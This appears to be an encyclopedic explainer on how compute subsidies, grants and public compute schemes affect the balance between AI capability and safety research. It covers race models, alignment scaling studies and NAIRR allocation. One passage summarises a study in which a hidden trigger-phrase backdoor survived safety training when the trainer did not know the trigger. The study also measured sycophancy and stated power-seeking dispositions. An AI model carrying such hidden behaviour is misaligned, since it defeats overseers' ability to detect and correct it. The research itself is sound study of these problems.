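# How compute subsidies and public funding shape AI capability and safety research

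## What compute subsidies and research grants are

Compute subsidies and research grants reduce what researchers pay to do artificial intelligence (AI) research. Governments, charitable foundations and companies that sell computing services provide them. Compute is the processing capacity used to train, test and run AI systems. A compute subsidy is any support that gives users compute for less than its market price, or for free. A research grant is money for a project, person or group. Recipients usually spend only part of it on compute and the rest on salaries, data and equipment.

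Public funding for compute predates the current interest in AI. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a survey of public compute schemes for the Ada Lovelace Institute, recounts how US defence agencies paid for much of the early work on supercomputers. National laboratories later used these machines for climate models and nuclear weapons simulations. Those seeking access now also include university AI labs, start-ups and charities that cannot afford the chips.

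### Why AI research needs compute

To train an artificial neural network, the dominant method in AI, a computer passes large amounts of text, images or other data through the network and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its output. Bigger networks and more data require more arithmetic. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, count compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms, and note that the performance of general-purpose models improves predictably as developers apply more compute. Researchers also need compute to test a model, because they have to run it, often thousands of times. Models that reason through a problem before answering use more compute for each answer.

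Compute is also easier to allocate and track than the other inputs. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but a chip running one person's experiment is unavailable for another's, so its owner can control access and measure each person's use. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip (typically a graphics processing unit, or GPU) running for one hour. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced that the cloud company Voltage Park would give American researchers one million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. That equals about 114 chips running nonstop for a year.

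More compute does not produce research by itself. Sastry and colleagues point out that the people who developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had about as much compute and data as their predecessors. A subsidy helps a team held back by the price of chips much more than one that lacks engineers.

### Capability research and safety research

Capability research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more, such as solve harder mathematics, write longer programs, or act for hours without help. Safety research is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. It includes testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon and tracing the internal computations that lead a model to a particular answer.

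Capability research and safety research are defined by their purposes, and the same work can serve both. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. Developers use it to make chatbots refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the chatbots better products.

*Safetywashing* (2024) finds that scores on some safety tests rise as models become more capable overall, so a developer can report safety progress after doing only ordinary capability work. For example, greater general capability can make a model more truthful, but it also makes the model more useful to someone with malicious plans. The paper asks researchers to publish how closely each new safety test's scores correlate with general capability. This matters to funders because a grant labeled "safety" may pay for work that companies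 would have done anyway to improve their products.

Capability and safety sometimes conflict. The safety tax is the extra cost, or lost performance, of making an AI system safe. *SAVeR²* (2026), a study of models that reason step by step, measures it as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training. In a hypothetical example, if a model solves 80 per cent of a set of problems before safety training and 76 per cent afterwards, the safety tax is four percentage points. If it solves 81 per cent afterwards, there is no tax. The result depends on the training method and the test, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions against assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

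### Changing a price, or adding to a budget

Support can either change the price a recipient pays for an additional GPU-hour or increase the recipient's budget without changing that price.

A university lab with $30,000 for compute can buy 10,000 GPU-hours at a market price of $3 per hour (both dollar figures are assumed). If a funder subsidizes half the price of every hour, the lab pays $1.50 per hour and can buy 20,000 hours, with the funder paying the other $30,000. If the funder instead gives the lab a $30,000 cash grant, the lab can buy the same 20,000 hours, but each additional hour still costs $3. Another 1,000-hour experiment would therefore cost the lab $1,500 under the subsidy and $3,000 under the grant. If the lab is choosing between that experiment and a few weeks of a research assistant's time, the subsidy makes the experiment more attractive, while the grant increases the lab's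 budget without changing the relative price of the two options.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies the same distinction to charges. A fee per token (a small chunk of text that a language model processes) makes firms use a model less, while a flat subscription fee doesn't affect how much they use it.

A lab's price elasticity of demand for compute is the percentage change in the amount it uses when the price rises by one per cent. If the price falls by one per cent and the lab uses 1.5 per cent more GPU-hours, its elasticity is −1.5. A lab that spends the same $30,000 on compute whatever the price has an elasticity of about −1.

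Free and discounted compute is usually capped, so the same programme can change the price of compute for a poor lab but only add to the budget of a rich one. Suppose a lab had planned to buy 15,000 hours at $3 each and then receives 10,000 hours free. It buys the other 5,000 and has $30,000 left over, just as if it had received a cash grant. A lab with no money for compute instead faces a price of zero up to the cap and can run experiments it couldn't afford before.

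### The five forms of support

| Form | Who pays | Who decides on its use | Price of the next GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free public compute | Taxpayers, through a public agency or supercomputer centre | The agency selects projects and sets the amount | Zero up to the ceiling, market price beyond it |
| Discounted compute or vouchers | Taxpayers, through payments to users or suppliers | The government sets who qualifies; the user chooses the work | Lower until the discount or voucher runs out |
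| Cash grants | Governments and foundations | The funder approves a project; the researcher chooses what to buy | Unchanged |
| Tax relief | Taxpayers, through lost revenue | The firm | Lower after tax, for spending that qualifies |
| Credits from suppliers | The company that sells the compute or the AI model | The supplier selects recipients; the researcher chooses the work, within the supplier's platform | Zero until the credits run out, and only with that supplier |

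EuroHPC, the European programme for sharing supercomputers, is a large example of free public compute. Researchers apply for time and pay nothing, and companies can take part if they commit to publishing their results. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, put its budget at about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. When a popular machine is free to use, people ask for more time than it can provide, so its operators ration time by rules or queues instead of by price. Giving an hour on a full machine to one project means that another project can't use it. Economists call the value of the best use given up in this way the shadow price. For example, if 1,000 free hours go to one project and the best project left waiting would have got $5,000 of value from them, the shadow price is $5 an hour.

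With vouchers and discounts, the government pays and private companies often supply the compute. India's national AI programme provides compute vouchers. Beijing's city government spends 100 million renminbi a year on compute subsidies for firms in large-model services, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), which models such a subsidy as a percentage cut in the cost of compute. Davies and Vipra worry that schemes of this type simply subsidise the established companies. This is a question of incidence, meaning how buyers and sellers divide the benefit of a subsidy. If the government pays $1 towards an hour of compute priced at $3 and the seller raises the price to $3.40, the buyer pays $2.40 and saves 60 cents, while the seller gains the other 40. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) raises the same issue for subsidies on the use of AI models, since a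 developer can change its licence fee in response. In the model used in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, consumers gain even though the money goes to the AI model's provider, but the policy is cost-effective only when compute and data preparation are already fairly cheap, which weakens the case for subsidising compute because it is expensive.

A cash grant is more flexible than a compute subsidy, within the grant's terms. Those terms may include an earmark, which is a condition that restricts the support to a named purpose. An earmark doesn't guarantee that total spending on that purpose will rise. For example, a lab that already spends $200,000 of its own money on safety research, and then receives $50,000 for safety research only, can meet the condition and move $50,000 of its own money to something else. This is called crowding out, which happens when a recipient or another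 funder spends less of its own money on the work because support arrived.

Tax relief does not require the government to choose projects. A firm spends first and pays less tax later. If the law lets a firm subtract 20 per cent of its research spending from its tax bill, and counts rented compute as research spending, a $3 GPU-hour costs $2.40 after tax (again with assumed figures). The firm must owe tax to benefit unless the government pays out the difference in cash, so relief without such a payout does little for universities and loss-making start-ups.

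Credits from suppliers have become a common way for researchers to get access to the leading models. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that offered researchers AI access in September 2026, six of them run by companies that build those models. Researchers mostly receive account credit or a user seat, and seldom get time on a chip of their own choosing. Six programmes did not state how long access lasts, and seven reported no measure of use or results. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026), a study of 104,226 scientific papers, notes that credits work only on one company's platform, whereas a donated chip can run any model. It found that papers acknowledging such credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use models with downloadable weights than comparable papers. This correlation is fragile, since it shrinks to 1.1 points and loses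 statistical significance among papers with complete data on the authors' countries.

### Why private spending may produce the wrong mix

The economic case for public support rests on spillovers (also called externalities), which are benefits or harms to people other than the one who decides and pays.

Some of the benefits of a company's research go to its rivals, who can read the paper, hire the researchers or copy the product. Suppose a project costs a company $10 million, earns it $8 million and is worth another $20 million to competitors and the public. The company turns the project down, even though the benefits add up to $28 million. Nagar and Eaves make this argument for university research, where researchers capture few of the returns because anyone can use the results. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) extends it to safety research, which also has high upfront costs,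 and finds strong reason to suspect that companies do too little exploratory safety work. The paper leaves open how much of the safety research society will need is exploratory and how much is routine improvement.

The harm AI causes can also fall on people other than its developer. Suppose a round of safety testing costs a developer $2 million and prevents $10 million of expected damage, of which $1 million would have hit the developer through lawsuits and lost customers, and $9 million would have hit other people. The developer can expect to save $1 million by skipping the tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review that grew out of a summit of governments, compares this situation to pollution and adds that a long delay between an action and its consequences further weakens the incentive to prevent harm. It also notes that direct studies of safety investment in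 the AI market are lacking, so the argument relies on theory and evidence from other industries.

Companies have a reason to do too little of both capability and safety research, because rivals can use the knowledge it produces. But they also have a reason to do more capability research than is good for everyone else, because they can sell the results while outsiders bear part of the damage those results make possible. With safety research, outsiders get most of the protection, which gives companies a second reason to do too little. It is therefore hard to say whether companies do too little AI research in total, but the claim that they give too small a share of it to safety is better founded.

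The case for public funding of safety research has limits, because companies also have selfish reasons to pay for safety. Tsoy models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which bear the cost of the model's mistakes. Competition generally drives those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may still invest too little, because its fees do not capture the full value of a safer model. The analysis covers everyday errors such as toxic output and bad advice, but not catastrophes. Lawsuits are a weak deterrent against catastrophes because a company cannot pay for damage greater than everything it owns. The law has so far done little to fill the gap. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary in February 2026.

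A subsidy can correct the mix of capability and safety research if it makes the neglected kind cheaper relative to the other. A general discount on compute does not do this, because it cuts the compute cost of both by the same percentage and lets the recipient choose between them. Suppose a lab spends 900 of its 1,000 GPU-hours on capability and 100 on safety. If a subsidy doubles its compute and the proportions stay the same, the lab adds 900 hours of capability work and 100 hours of safety work. Whether the resulting system is safer depends on how much harder a stronger system is to make safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who race each other and split their compute between safety and performance. In the model, if the developers are identical, cheaper compute for all of them makes a disaster more likely when gains in performance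 outpace gains in safety, and less likely when they do not.

### What the support has to change

Public funding is small compared with what the largest AI developers spend. On 1 September 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced a five-year, $35 million NSF award to run the national AI research resource, which connects US researchers with public and donated compute (Bruch, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had compute costs of $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Spread evenly, the NSF award comes to $3.5 million per half-year, or about $1 for every $2,500 of Anthropic's compute costs.

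The comparison is not quite fair because the two figures cover different costs. The $35 million pays for operations such as user support, training and a web portal. It does not pay for the chips, because NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), rules out buying or running the hardware that researchers use. Public agencies and companies supply that hardware separately. Anthropic's bill includes the compute that serves paying customers.

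Even a fair comparison of totals would be a poor guide to what the support achieves. A million dollars of compute may change nothing but the accounts of a company that was about to buy it anyway, while a university team that could not otherwise run a large model may use the same amount to do work that nobody else would have done. The question for every form of support, whether for capability or safety, is which research would not have happened without it.

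## How cheaper compute changes the balance between safety and capability work

In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a general discount on compute can make a race between AI developers either safer or more dangerous. When the developers are identical, the outcome depends on one ratio, which experiments have begun to estimate roughly.

### A race in which developers buy compute

Each developer in the race buys compute at a price r per unit and splits it between performance (capability research) and safety. Two formulas turn compute into results:

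- performance: p = B·Xp^β
- safety: s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

Xp and Xs are the amounts of compute the developer puts into performance and safety, and B and A measure how productive the developer is at each. The exponents β and α are elasticities. If β is 0.5, performance grows with the square root of compute, so doubling performance takes four times the compute.

The factor p^(−θ) links safety to performance, and θ represents the safety tax in the model. At θ = 1, a developer that doubles performance without adding safety compute halves its safety. At θ = 0, performance does not affect safety. A negative θ means better systems are easier to make safe, which could happen in a market like self-driving cars, where customers are unlikely to buy a car that performs well but crashes.

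The number s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so the probability of safety is s/(1+s). Odds of 10, for example, give a probability of 10/11, or about 91 per cent. In the main version of the model, each developer can cause a disaster independently, so the probability that none does is the product of their individual probabilities of safety. In a second version, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

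A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. If one developer has a performance of 60 and its only rival has 40, it wins 60 per cent of the time. The winner gets a prize worth 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and every developer loses d. In the main version, a developer's expected payoff is therefore σq − (1−σ)d − r(Xs + Xp), where q is its chance of winning and σ is the chance that nobody causes a disaster. Because a higher σ benefits everyone in the race, while a higher q benefits only the developer that achieves it, at its rivals' expense, each developer has a reason to leave some of the safety work to others.

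Jensen and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of purchases at which no developer can do better by changing only its own. They could not find a formula for it, so they solve the model by computer.

### When cheaper compute lowers safety

Suppose a developer multiplies both its safety compute and its performance compute by c. The extra safety compute multiplies safety, s, by c^α. The extra performance compute multiplies performance, p, by c^β, and the better system is harder to make safe, which multiplies s by c^(−θβ). Together these changes multiply s by c^(α−θβ), so safety rises if α is greater than θβ and falls if α is smaller.

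This gives the paper's Claim 1: when developers are identical, cheaper compute lowers safety exactly when θ is greater than α/β. (The paper's introduction words the condition the wrong way round, but its abstract, its Claim 1 and its algebra agree.)

For example, assume that α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold for θ is 1, and that s starts at 10. The developer then doubles both kinds of compute.

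| θ | s after doubling both inputs | Chance that one developer causes no disaster | Chance that neither of two causes one | Growth in safety compute that would have kept s at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.9 | 92.2% | 85.1% | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 10 | 90.9% | 82.6% | 2 times |
| 1.5 | 8.4 | 89.4% | 79.9% | 2.8 times |

The table does not show an equilibrium because it holds the split between safety and performance fixed, whereas developers who see the danger change will divide their compute differently. For two identical developers with θ = 1.5 and a disaster cost of half the prize (again assumed), halving the price of compute leads each, in the model's equilibrium, to buy 1.8 times as much performance compute and 2.1 times as much safety compute. The split shifts towards safety, but keeping s at 10 would have taken 2.4 times as much safety compute, so s falls to about 9.3. This is a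 smaller fall than the table suggests. At θ = 1 the price of compute has no effect on s, even after developers adjust.

In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the paper, Jensen concludes that more expensive compute makes the race safer if safety research needs a growing share of compute as systems improve. He describes this as another way to make the argument for slowing AI development. Anyone who offers every racing developer the same discount in the hope of more safety is assuming that this share can shrink.

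### What experiments say about the ratio

The part of the model about performance is well supported. Bengio and colleagues report that extra compute has produced predictable gains across six orders of magnitude of model size. They warn that this pattern could break down beyond current experience, and that it predicts technical scores, not economic value. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it improved about as much as the trend implied.

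Jensen and colleagues assumed a similar power law for safety but acknowledged that far less research supports it. They pointed to a few safety benchmarks on which scores improve steadily with compute.

A researcher can test Claim 1 without measuring θ, α and β separately. If performance compute grows by a factor of c, safety compute has to grow by c^(θβ/α) to keep s constant. That exponent is above 1 exactly when cheaper compute lowers safety. The test is to take models of several sizes, record how much compute it takes to bring each up to the same safety standard, and see how fast that amount grows with performance compute. This gives the ratio θβ/α, but not θ itself.

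Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured how the compute needed for safety grows relative to training compute in two small studies, after finding no earlier paper that measured it directly. One study reanalysed public data on classifiers, such as spam filters, that other researchers had built from Pythia, a family of open language models. The classifiers had between 7.6 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the researchers had trained each one to resist attacks by repeatedly attacking it and training it on the results. Canale calculated how much compute it took to reduce the attacks' success rate to 10 per cent. For the spam filters, this amount grew as model size to the power 0.60, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.42 to 0.78. The compute used for the original training of these models grows in proportion to their size, so an exponent below 1 means that defence compute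 grew more slowly than training compute. The defence used about 0.3 per cent of original training compute for the smallest model and 0.03 per cent for the largest.

On this measure, cheaper compute would favour safety. The figure may be too low, because the smaller models went through more rounds of training, which probably inflated their costs. It also applies to only one training method. When the researchers trained the classifiers against a weaker kind of attack, no model of any size reached the target. Canale also held attack strength fixed, although attackers can buy cheaper compute too. In the study that produced the data, attacks improved faster with scale than this kind of defence did.

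Canale's other study applied one correction method per problem to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The compute needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size (an exponent of −0.05). The exponent was 0.48 for stated dispositions, such as a wish for power, and 0.89 for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. The sycophancy estimate was too uncertain to tell whether the exponent is above or below 1. For both false answers and dispositions, the compute needed rose more steeply among the larger models than among the smaller ones.

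Canale also planted a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off. Safety training removed it within 128 to 256 examples when the trainer knew the phrase, but the behaviour survived at four of the five sizes tested when the trainer did not. More compute helped little when the trainer did not know what to look for. The formula s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ) has no term for whether the trainer knows this, though a very low A might represent not knowing.

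An average exponent can be misleading when different problems have different exponents. Suppose one problem takes 9 units of compute to correct in a small model, with an exponent of 0.5, and another takes 1 unit, with an exponent of 1.5 (assumed numbers). In a model 100 times larger, they take 90 and 1,000 units. The total has grown 109-fold, slightly faster than the model, and the second problem's share has risen from a tenth to 92 per cent. Canale proves that, in general, when compute requirements add up in this way, measurements on small models underestimate how fast the total grows in large ones, and the fastest-growing requirement eventually determines the total's growth rate.

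So the ratio appears to be below 1 for some known, correctable faults in models that are small by 2026 standards. Canale makes no claim about the most advanced systems. The studies also measure the cost of applying a known fix, but much safety research consists of finding new ones.

### Subsidising one developer

A compute discount can go to only some developers. Cloud companies already make special deals with particular AI firms, and a government can do the same. Jensen and colleagues therefore let the price of compute differ between two developers.

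Claim 2 is that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the funder wishes, provided that the developers lose something if a disaster happens. As the subsidised developer's price for compute approaches zero, its rival becomes practically unable to compete. The subsidised developer then no longer has to push hard for performance and can put its nearly free compute into safety.

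Smaller subsidies can reduce safety instead. Unless θ is low, safety at first falls as compute gets cheaper for one developer, and it recovers only when the price gets very low. The formula for winning explains much of this. When two developers are level, one that doubles its performance raises its chance of winning from 50 to 67 per cent. When it is already 20 times ahead, doubling raises its chance only from 95 to 98 per cent, which is hardly worth the added danger. With a moderate discount, the favoured developer can still improve its chance of winning substantially by raising performance, so it uses part of the cheap compute to pull ahead. The rival is still close enough to win and may cut safety to keep up.

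If a funder can afford only a moderate subsidy, who should get it? Jensen and colleagues tested half-price compute in a race where one developer was twice as productive at performance as the other (Claim 3). The answer depends on θ:

- When θ is high, a discount for the stronger developer is safer than one for the weaker developer or for both, but giving no discount at all is safest.
- When θ is moderately high, a discount for the stronger developer alone is the best option, because the larger lead takes pressure off it.
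- When θ is low and both developers can cause a disaster, helping the weaker one is better than helping the stronger one. Both are willing to invest in safety at that point, and a wider gap would push the weaker one to cut corners.

If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the stronger developer is the better of the two whenever θ is above −1.

These results are in tension with the usual aim of public compute schemes, which is to help those who have too little. When developers are racing and the safety tax is substantial, bringing a laggard level with the leader makes both more inclined to cut corners on safety. But a university lab that publishes its findings and has no product to launch is not in this race, so the model is no reason to withhold compute from it.

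In the model, helping the more careful developer is not always safer. Jensen and colleagues first define a careful developer as one that believes safety is hard to achieve, meaning that A is low. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the other developer thinks safety is trivially easy, helping the careful one is safer, whatever the model's other settings (Claim 4). If the other developer is only somewhat too optimistic, helping the optimist can be safer. Claim 4 does not hold when both developers can cause a disaster.

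They also tried a second definition, in which the careful developer is the one that expects more harm from a disaster. In one test, that developer expected twice as much harm as its rival did, and a discount for the less worried developer was safer at every value of θ. A less worried developer reacts strongly to falling behind, so a discount for its careful rival leads it to drop safety work, and the rival may not be able to make up the difference. A discount for the less worried developer eases the pressure on it to compete, and its careful rival sacrifices less safety to catch up. The ranking reversed at high θ under other assumptions about productivity, so the result does not support a general policy of funding less careful developers. But it does show that a funder cannot judge a moderate subsidy by the recipient's attitude to safety alone.

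Much of this depends on the idea that developers cut corners when they fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a game in which paired participants repeatedly chose between safe moves, which advanced them one step, and unsafe moves, which advanced them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately but raised their own risk of a setback. Players who were behind chose the unsafe move more often than players who were ahead. This evidence is modest because the effect came from a later exploratory analysis and was statistically significant in one version of it (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The data supported neither of the preregistered hypotheses, which concerned the level of risk and players' attitudes to it. An opponent's unsafe move in the previous round was a much more reliable predictor of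 unsafe play than race position. People playing a short game may also behave differently from the board of an AI company.

### How far to trust the model

Jensen and colleagues solved the model for a large but finite set of parameter values and accepted a claim if it held at every one, so their claims are not proved. Algebra also supports Claim 1, but the results on moderate subsidies to one developer rest mainly on these numerical checks.

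The model also assumes a fixed prize, so a developer gains from being better than its rivals but not from having a better system as such. Jensen and colleagues note that Claim 2 would not strictly hold without this assumption, because a developer with free compute and no competitor would still have a reason to improve performance. The model's omission of concentrated power is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to act on Claim 2. A subsidy big enough to end the race would leave one company in control of a potentially disastrous technology, but the disaster is the only harm included in the model, so the monopoly itself adds none.

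Compute is the model's only input. If safety work depends more on scarce researchers than capability work does, a compute discount favours capability, which the model cannot show. Developers also use compute to serve customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, adds this third use and finds that developers can move compute from serving customers to safety without slowing capability research. In his scenario, doing so early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. Gan assumes the returns to safety compute in this calculation.

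Jensen and colleagues also model the race as a single moment, although safety knowledge takes time to build up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs over the months in which AI takes over AI research. Its illustrative scenario assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if the labs race, and in that case the period lasts 18 months. A common limit on the share of compute used for capability research extends the period to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4.1 per cent. Requiring every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent while the race continues lowers the chance only to 53.6 per cent.

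In Gan's baseline, a general compute subsidy can raise the danger from AI, because he assumes that safety learning depends on the share of compute a lab devotes to safety, regardless of the amount. If a subsidy doubles every lab's compute and the shares stay the same, capability research speeds up but safety learning does not, so labs reach each new level of capability with less safety knowledge. The conclusion could reverse if safety knowledge did not grow with time at all, because a slower race would then only expose people to each dangerous system for longer. As with θ, the answer depends on an assumption about safety research that nobody has measured properly.

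Even fast safety progress may not end a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment and can pause, which developers in Jensen and colleagues' model cannot do. In the 2026 model, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

The 2023 model also doesn't let developers enter or leave the race, although a subsidy might well bring in new ones. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. More resources per firm always bring artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broadly human-level abilities) sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses at a critical number of firms. Above that number, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Claim 1 has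 no such cutoff. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can also hold firms back, because each may wait for its rivals to try a risky technology first. A subsidy that encourages entry would then correct this waiting in some cases while making a race to the bottom more likely in others.

Given the above, little more than the general point of Claim 1 still holds. The recommendations about whom to subsidise depend on assumptions that a government is unlikely to be able to check.

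### Rewarding safe developers and penalising unsafe ones

None of the subsidies discussed so far depend on what the recipient does with the compute. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) studies incentives that depend on behaviour. In its model, pairs of teams race over many rounds. Working safely costs money and moves a team forward at speed 1, while working unsafely costs nothing and moves it faster, for example at speed 1.5. The first team to finish wins a large prize, but if it worked unsafely, a disaster may wipe out its gains. Over time, teams copy successful strategies.

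With those speeds, the outcome depends on the probability of disaster for a team that always skips safety:

- Below 33 per cent, everyone is better off if all teams work unsafely. At 20 per cent, for instance, they progress 1.5 times as fast and keep their gains 80 per cent of the time, which is worth 1.2 times the safe result.
- Between 33 and 78 per cent, everyone would be better off if all teams worked safely, but unsafe teams win the races and others copy them.
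- Above 78 per cent, unsafe work is so risky that safe teams prevail without any help.

In this model, the other teams provide the incentives that Jensen and colleagues describe as government taxes and subsidies. A safe team can slow an unsafe one, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it, or speed up another safe team by sharing knowledge or staff. Either way, it gives up some of its own speed.

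In the middle range, where incentives are needed, Han and colleagues find that penalties usually reduce unsafe work at least as well as rewards. Rewards do better only when they slow the giver a lot and speed up the recipient much more. If a reward reduces the giver's speed by 1.5 units and raises the recipient's by 3, the rewarding strategy has an advantage over unsafe work at any disaster probability above 44 per cent. Working safely without giving rewards has that advantage only above 78 per cent. But teams that give rewards rarely last, because safe teams that accept rewards and give none do better. A public funder would not have this problem because it is not in the race, though Han and colleagues did not model one.

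When the risk is low, strong penalties suppress fast work that would have left everyone better off, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards do not have this effect. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while the level of risk is unknown, and that penalties may work better once it is known to be high. This conclusion depends on their model's assumption that a disaster harms only the team that took the risk, which is a poor fit for AI. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a disaster harms every developer. If outsiders were also harmed in Han and colleagues' model, unsafe work would benefit everyone in a narrower range of conditions, and the case against penalties would be weaker.

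Tsoy reaches a compatible result for everyday errors in commercial models. Audits and fines raise safety investment without public money, but they reduce profits and may slow adoption. Subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, and the public pays for them.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which teams choose whether to sign a binding promise to work safely, and only those that sign and then break it are penalised. In a short race, this improves results at every level of risk considered, without the over-regulation that comes from penalising all unsafe work. Compute would be an obvious thing to offer in return for such a promise. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that exchange a discount for a set level of safety, and Jensen judges in a summary that a discount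 for developers that pass a safety audit is probably much better than a change in price alone. A funder could also restrict the discount to safety work, so that capability research stays at full price. Unlike a general discount on compute, all of these arrangements require someone to check what developers do.

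## How public compute is rationed and which projects that selects

Agencies that give away compute already have to review what applicants plan to do with it, because demand for free GPU-hours exceeds supply. Their selection rules determine which research the subsidy supports, and some of these rules unintentionally favour certain kinds of work.

### What a price of zero does

Suppose a public machine has 10,000 GPU-hours to give away, and three projects could each use all of them (all figures are assumed).

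| Project | Value of 10,000 GPU-hours | Value per hour | Worth buying at $3 an hour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: searching language models for hidden behaviour | $60,000 | $6.00 | Yes |
| B: training a model to recognise crop diseases | $35,000 | $3.50 | Yes |
| C: repeating an old experiment with minor changes | $12,000 | $1.20 | No |

If the operator charged $3 an hour, team C would drop out without anyone reviewing its application. At $4, team B would drop out too. If compute is free, all three teams apply for a total of 30,000 hours when only 10,000 are available, and each says its work is important.

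The best choice is A. B is then the best project left waiting, so the shadow price is $3.50 an hour. An operator that picks C instead of A loses $48,000 of value. Choosing at random would produce about $35,700 on average, so reviewers are worth their cost only if they do better than that with the little they know about each project.

Charging the market price shuts out teams that can't pay it. If the team behind A has only $5,000, it can't buy the hours for $30,000, however good its idea is, and B gets them. Much of the benefit of A may also go to people who would never pay for it. These are good reasons to give compute away, but the operator then has to estimate a value that a buyer with enough money would have revealed by paying.

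Applicants also have a reason to ask for more than they need. Suppose three projects each need 10,000 hours on a machine with 15,000 available, and the operator cuts all requests by the same proportion. If everyone is honest, each team gets 5,000 hours. If only one team doubles its request, it gets 7,500 and the others get 3,750 each. If all three double their requests, they each get 5,000 again, and the operator can't tell from the requests how much they need. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) instead scales requests for ordinary processors (CPUs) according to the application's score and the size of the request.

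### An application to the US national resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. NSF leads it, and other federal agencies, companies and charities contribute compute, data and software. Two slide decks for applicants explain how to get access to these resources: *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) and *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026).

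The research must involve AI, and everyone who uses the compute must work through an eligible US organisation. Universities and non-profits qualify, and companies sometimes do. People who aren't US citizens can use most of the resources. Recipients must make their results openly available, which rules out companies that want to keep their models secret.

A team new to this kind of work can begin with a start-up allocation, which gives it a capped amount of time on one resource for up to three months. The team applies through an online form, with an optional one-page document, and gets an answer within two weeks. It can then find out how long its programs take to run before asking for more time.

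A full allocation lasts up to 12 months and requires a proposal of at most three pages. About one page covers the scientific goal, and about one page covers the compute estimate. The rest covers the team's experience and the help it will need.

Michael and Middelkoop give an example of a poorly justified compute estimate. One applicant asked for 18,000 node-hours on a machine with four Nvidia A100 chips per node, which comes to 72,000 GPU-hours. The applicant said that similar experiments had taken between 1,000 and 2,000 GPU-hours each, but didn't explain why the project needed the equivalent of 36 to 72 of them. The request would have taken up all 48 A100 chips that NAIRR lists for that machine over two months.

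In an example they rate as excellent, the team had already measured that one training run took about 500 GPU-hours on an A100. It listed 200 runs across four tasks and split the work between two machines, which gave 50,000 GPU-hours on one and 25,000 hours on a different type of chip on the other. A reviewer can follow every step. But it is much easier to check that a run takes 500 hours than to judge whether the project needs 200 runs or 100. The calculation makes padding harder without showing what the results would be worth. (Reviewers may not check the sums very closely either. Another example rated excellent puts a monthly bill for an OpenAI model at $1,335, when its own figures add up to $1,375.)

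At least two reviewers read each proposal, in rounds held about once a month. They apply six criteria:

- how well the project fits NAIRR's focus areas
- whether it is ready to start and likely to make progress soon
- whether the technical approach is feasible
- whether it needs what NAIRR offers
- whether the team has relevant knowledge and experience
- whether the team has justified its estimate of resources.

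Applicants should also show that their method has scientific merit or has passed an earlier review. Most of the criteria concern whether the team can use the hours well, and none directly concerns how valuable the results would be. The focus areas come closest to addressing value, and NSF can change them. For example, the NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* describes an early call that emphasised safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

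A committee with members from every resource provider then matches the chosen proposals to machines or services. It can change the amount or offer a different resource. Applicants hear back within three months and then need one to three weeks to set up.

Companies that donate compute therefore have a say in where projects go. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to be hidden from the other partners, which could matter to a researcher who plans to look for faults in a partner's product. Brandi Geurkink, who heads the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew (2025) that government-sponsored compute can help researchers as long as there are measures to keep their work independent.

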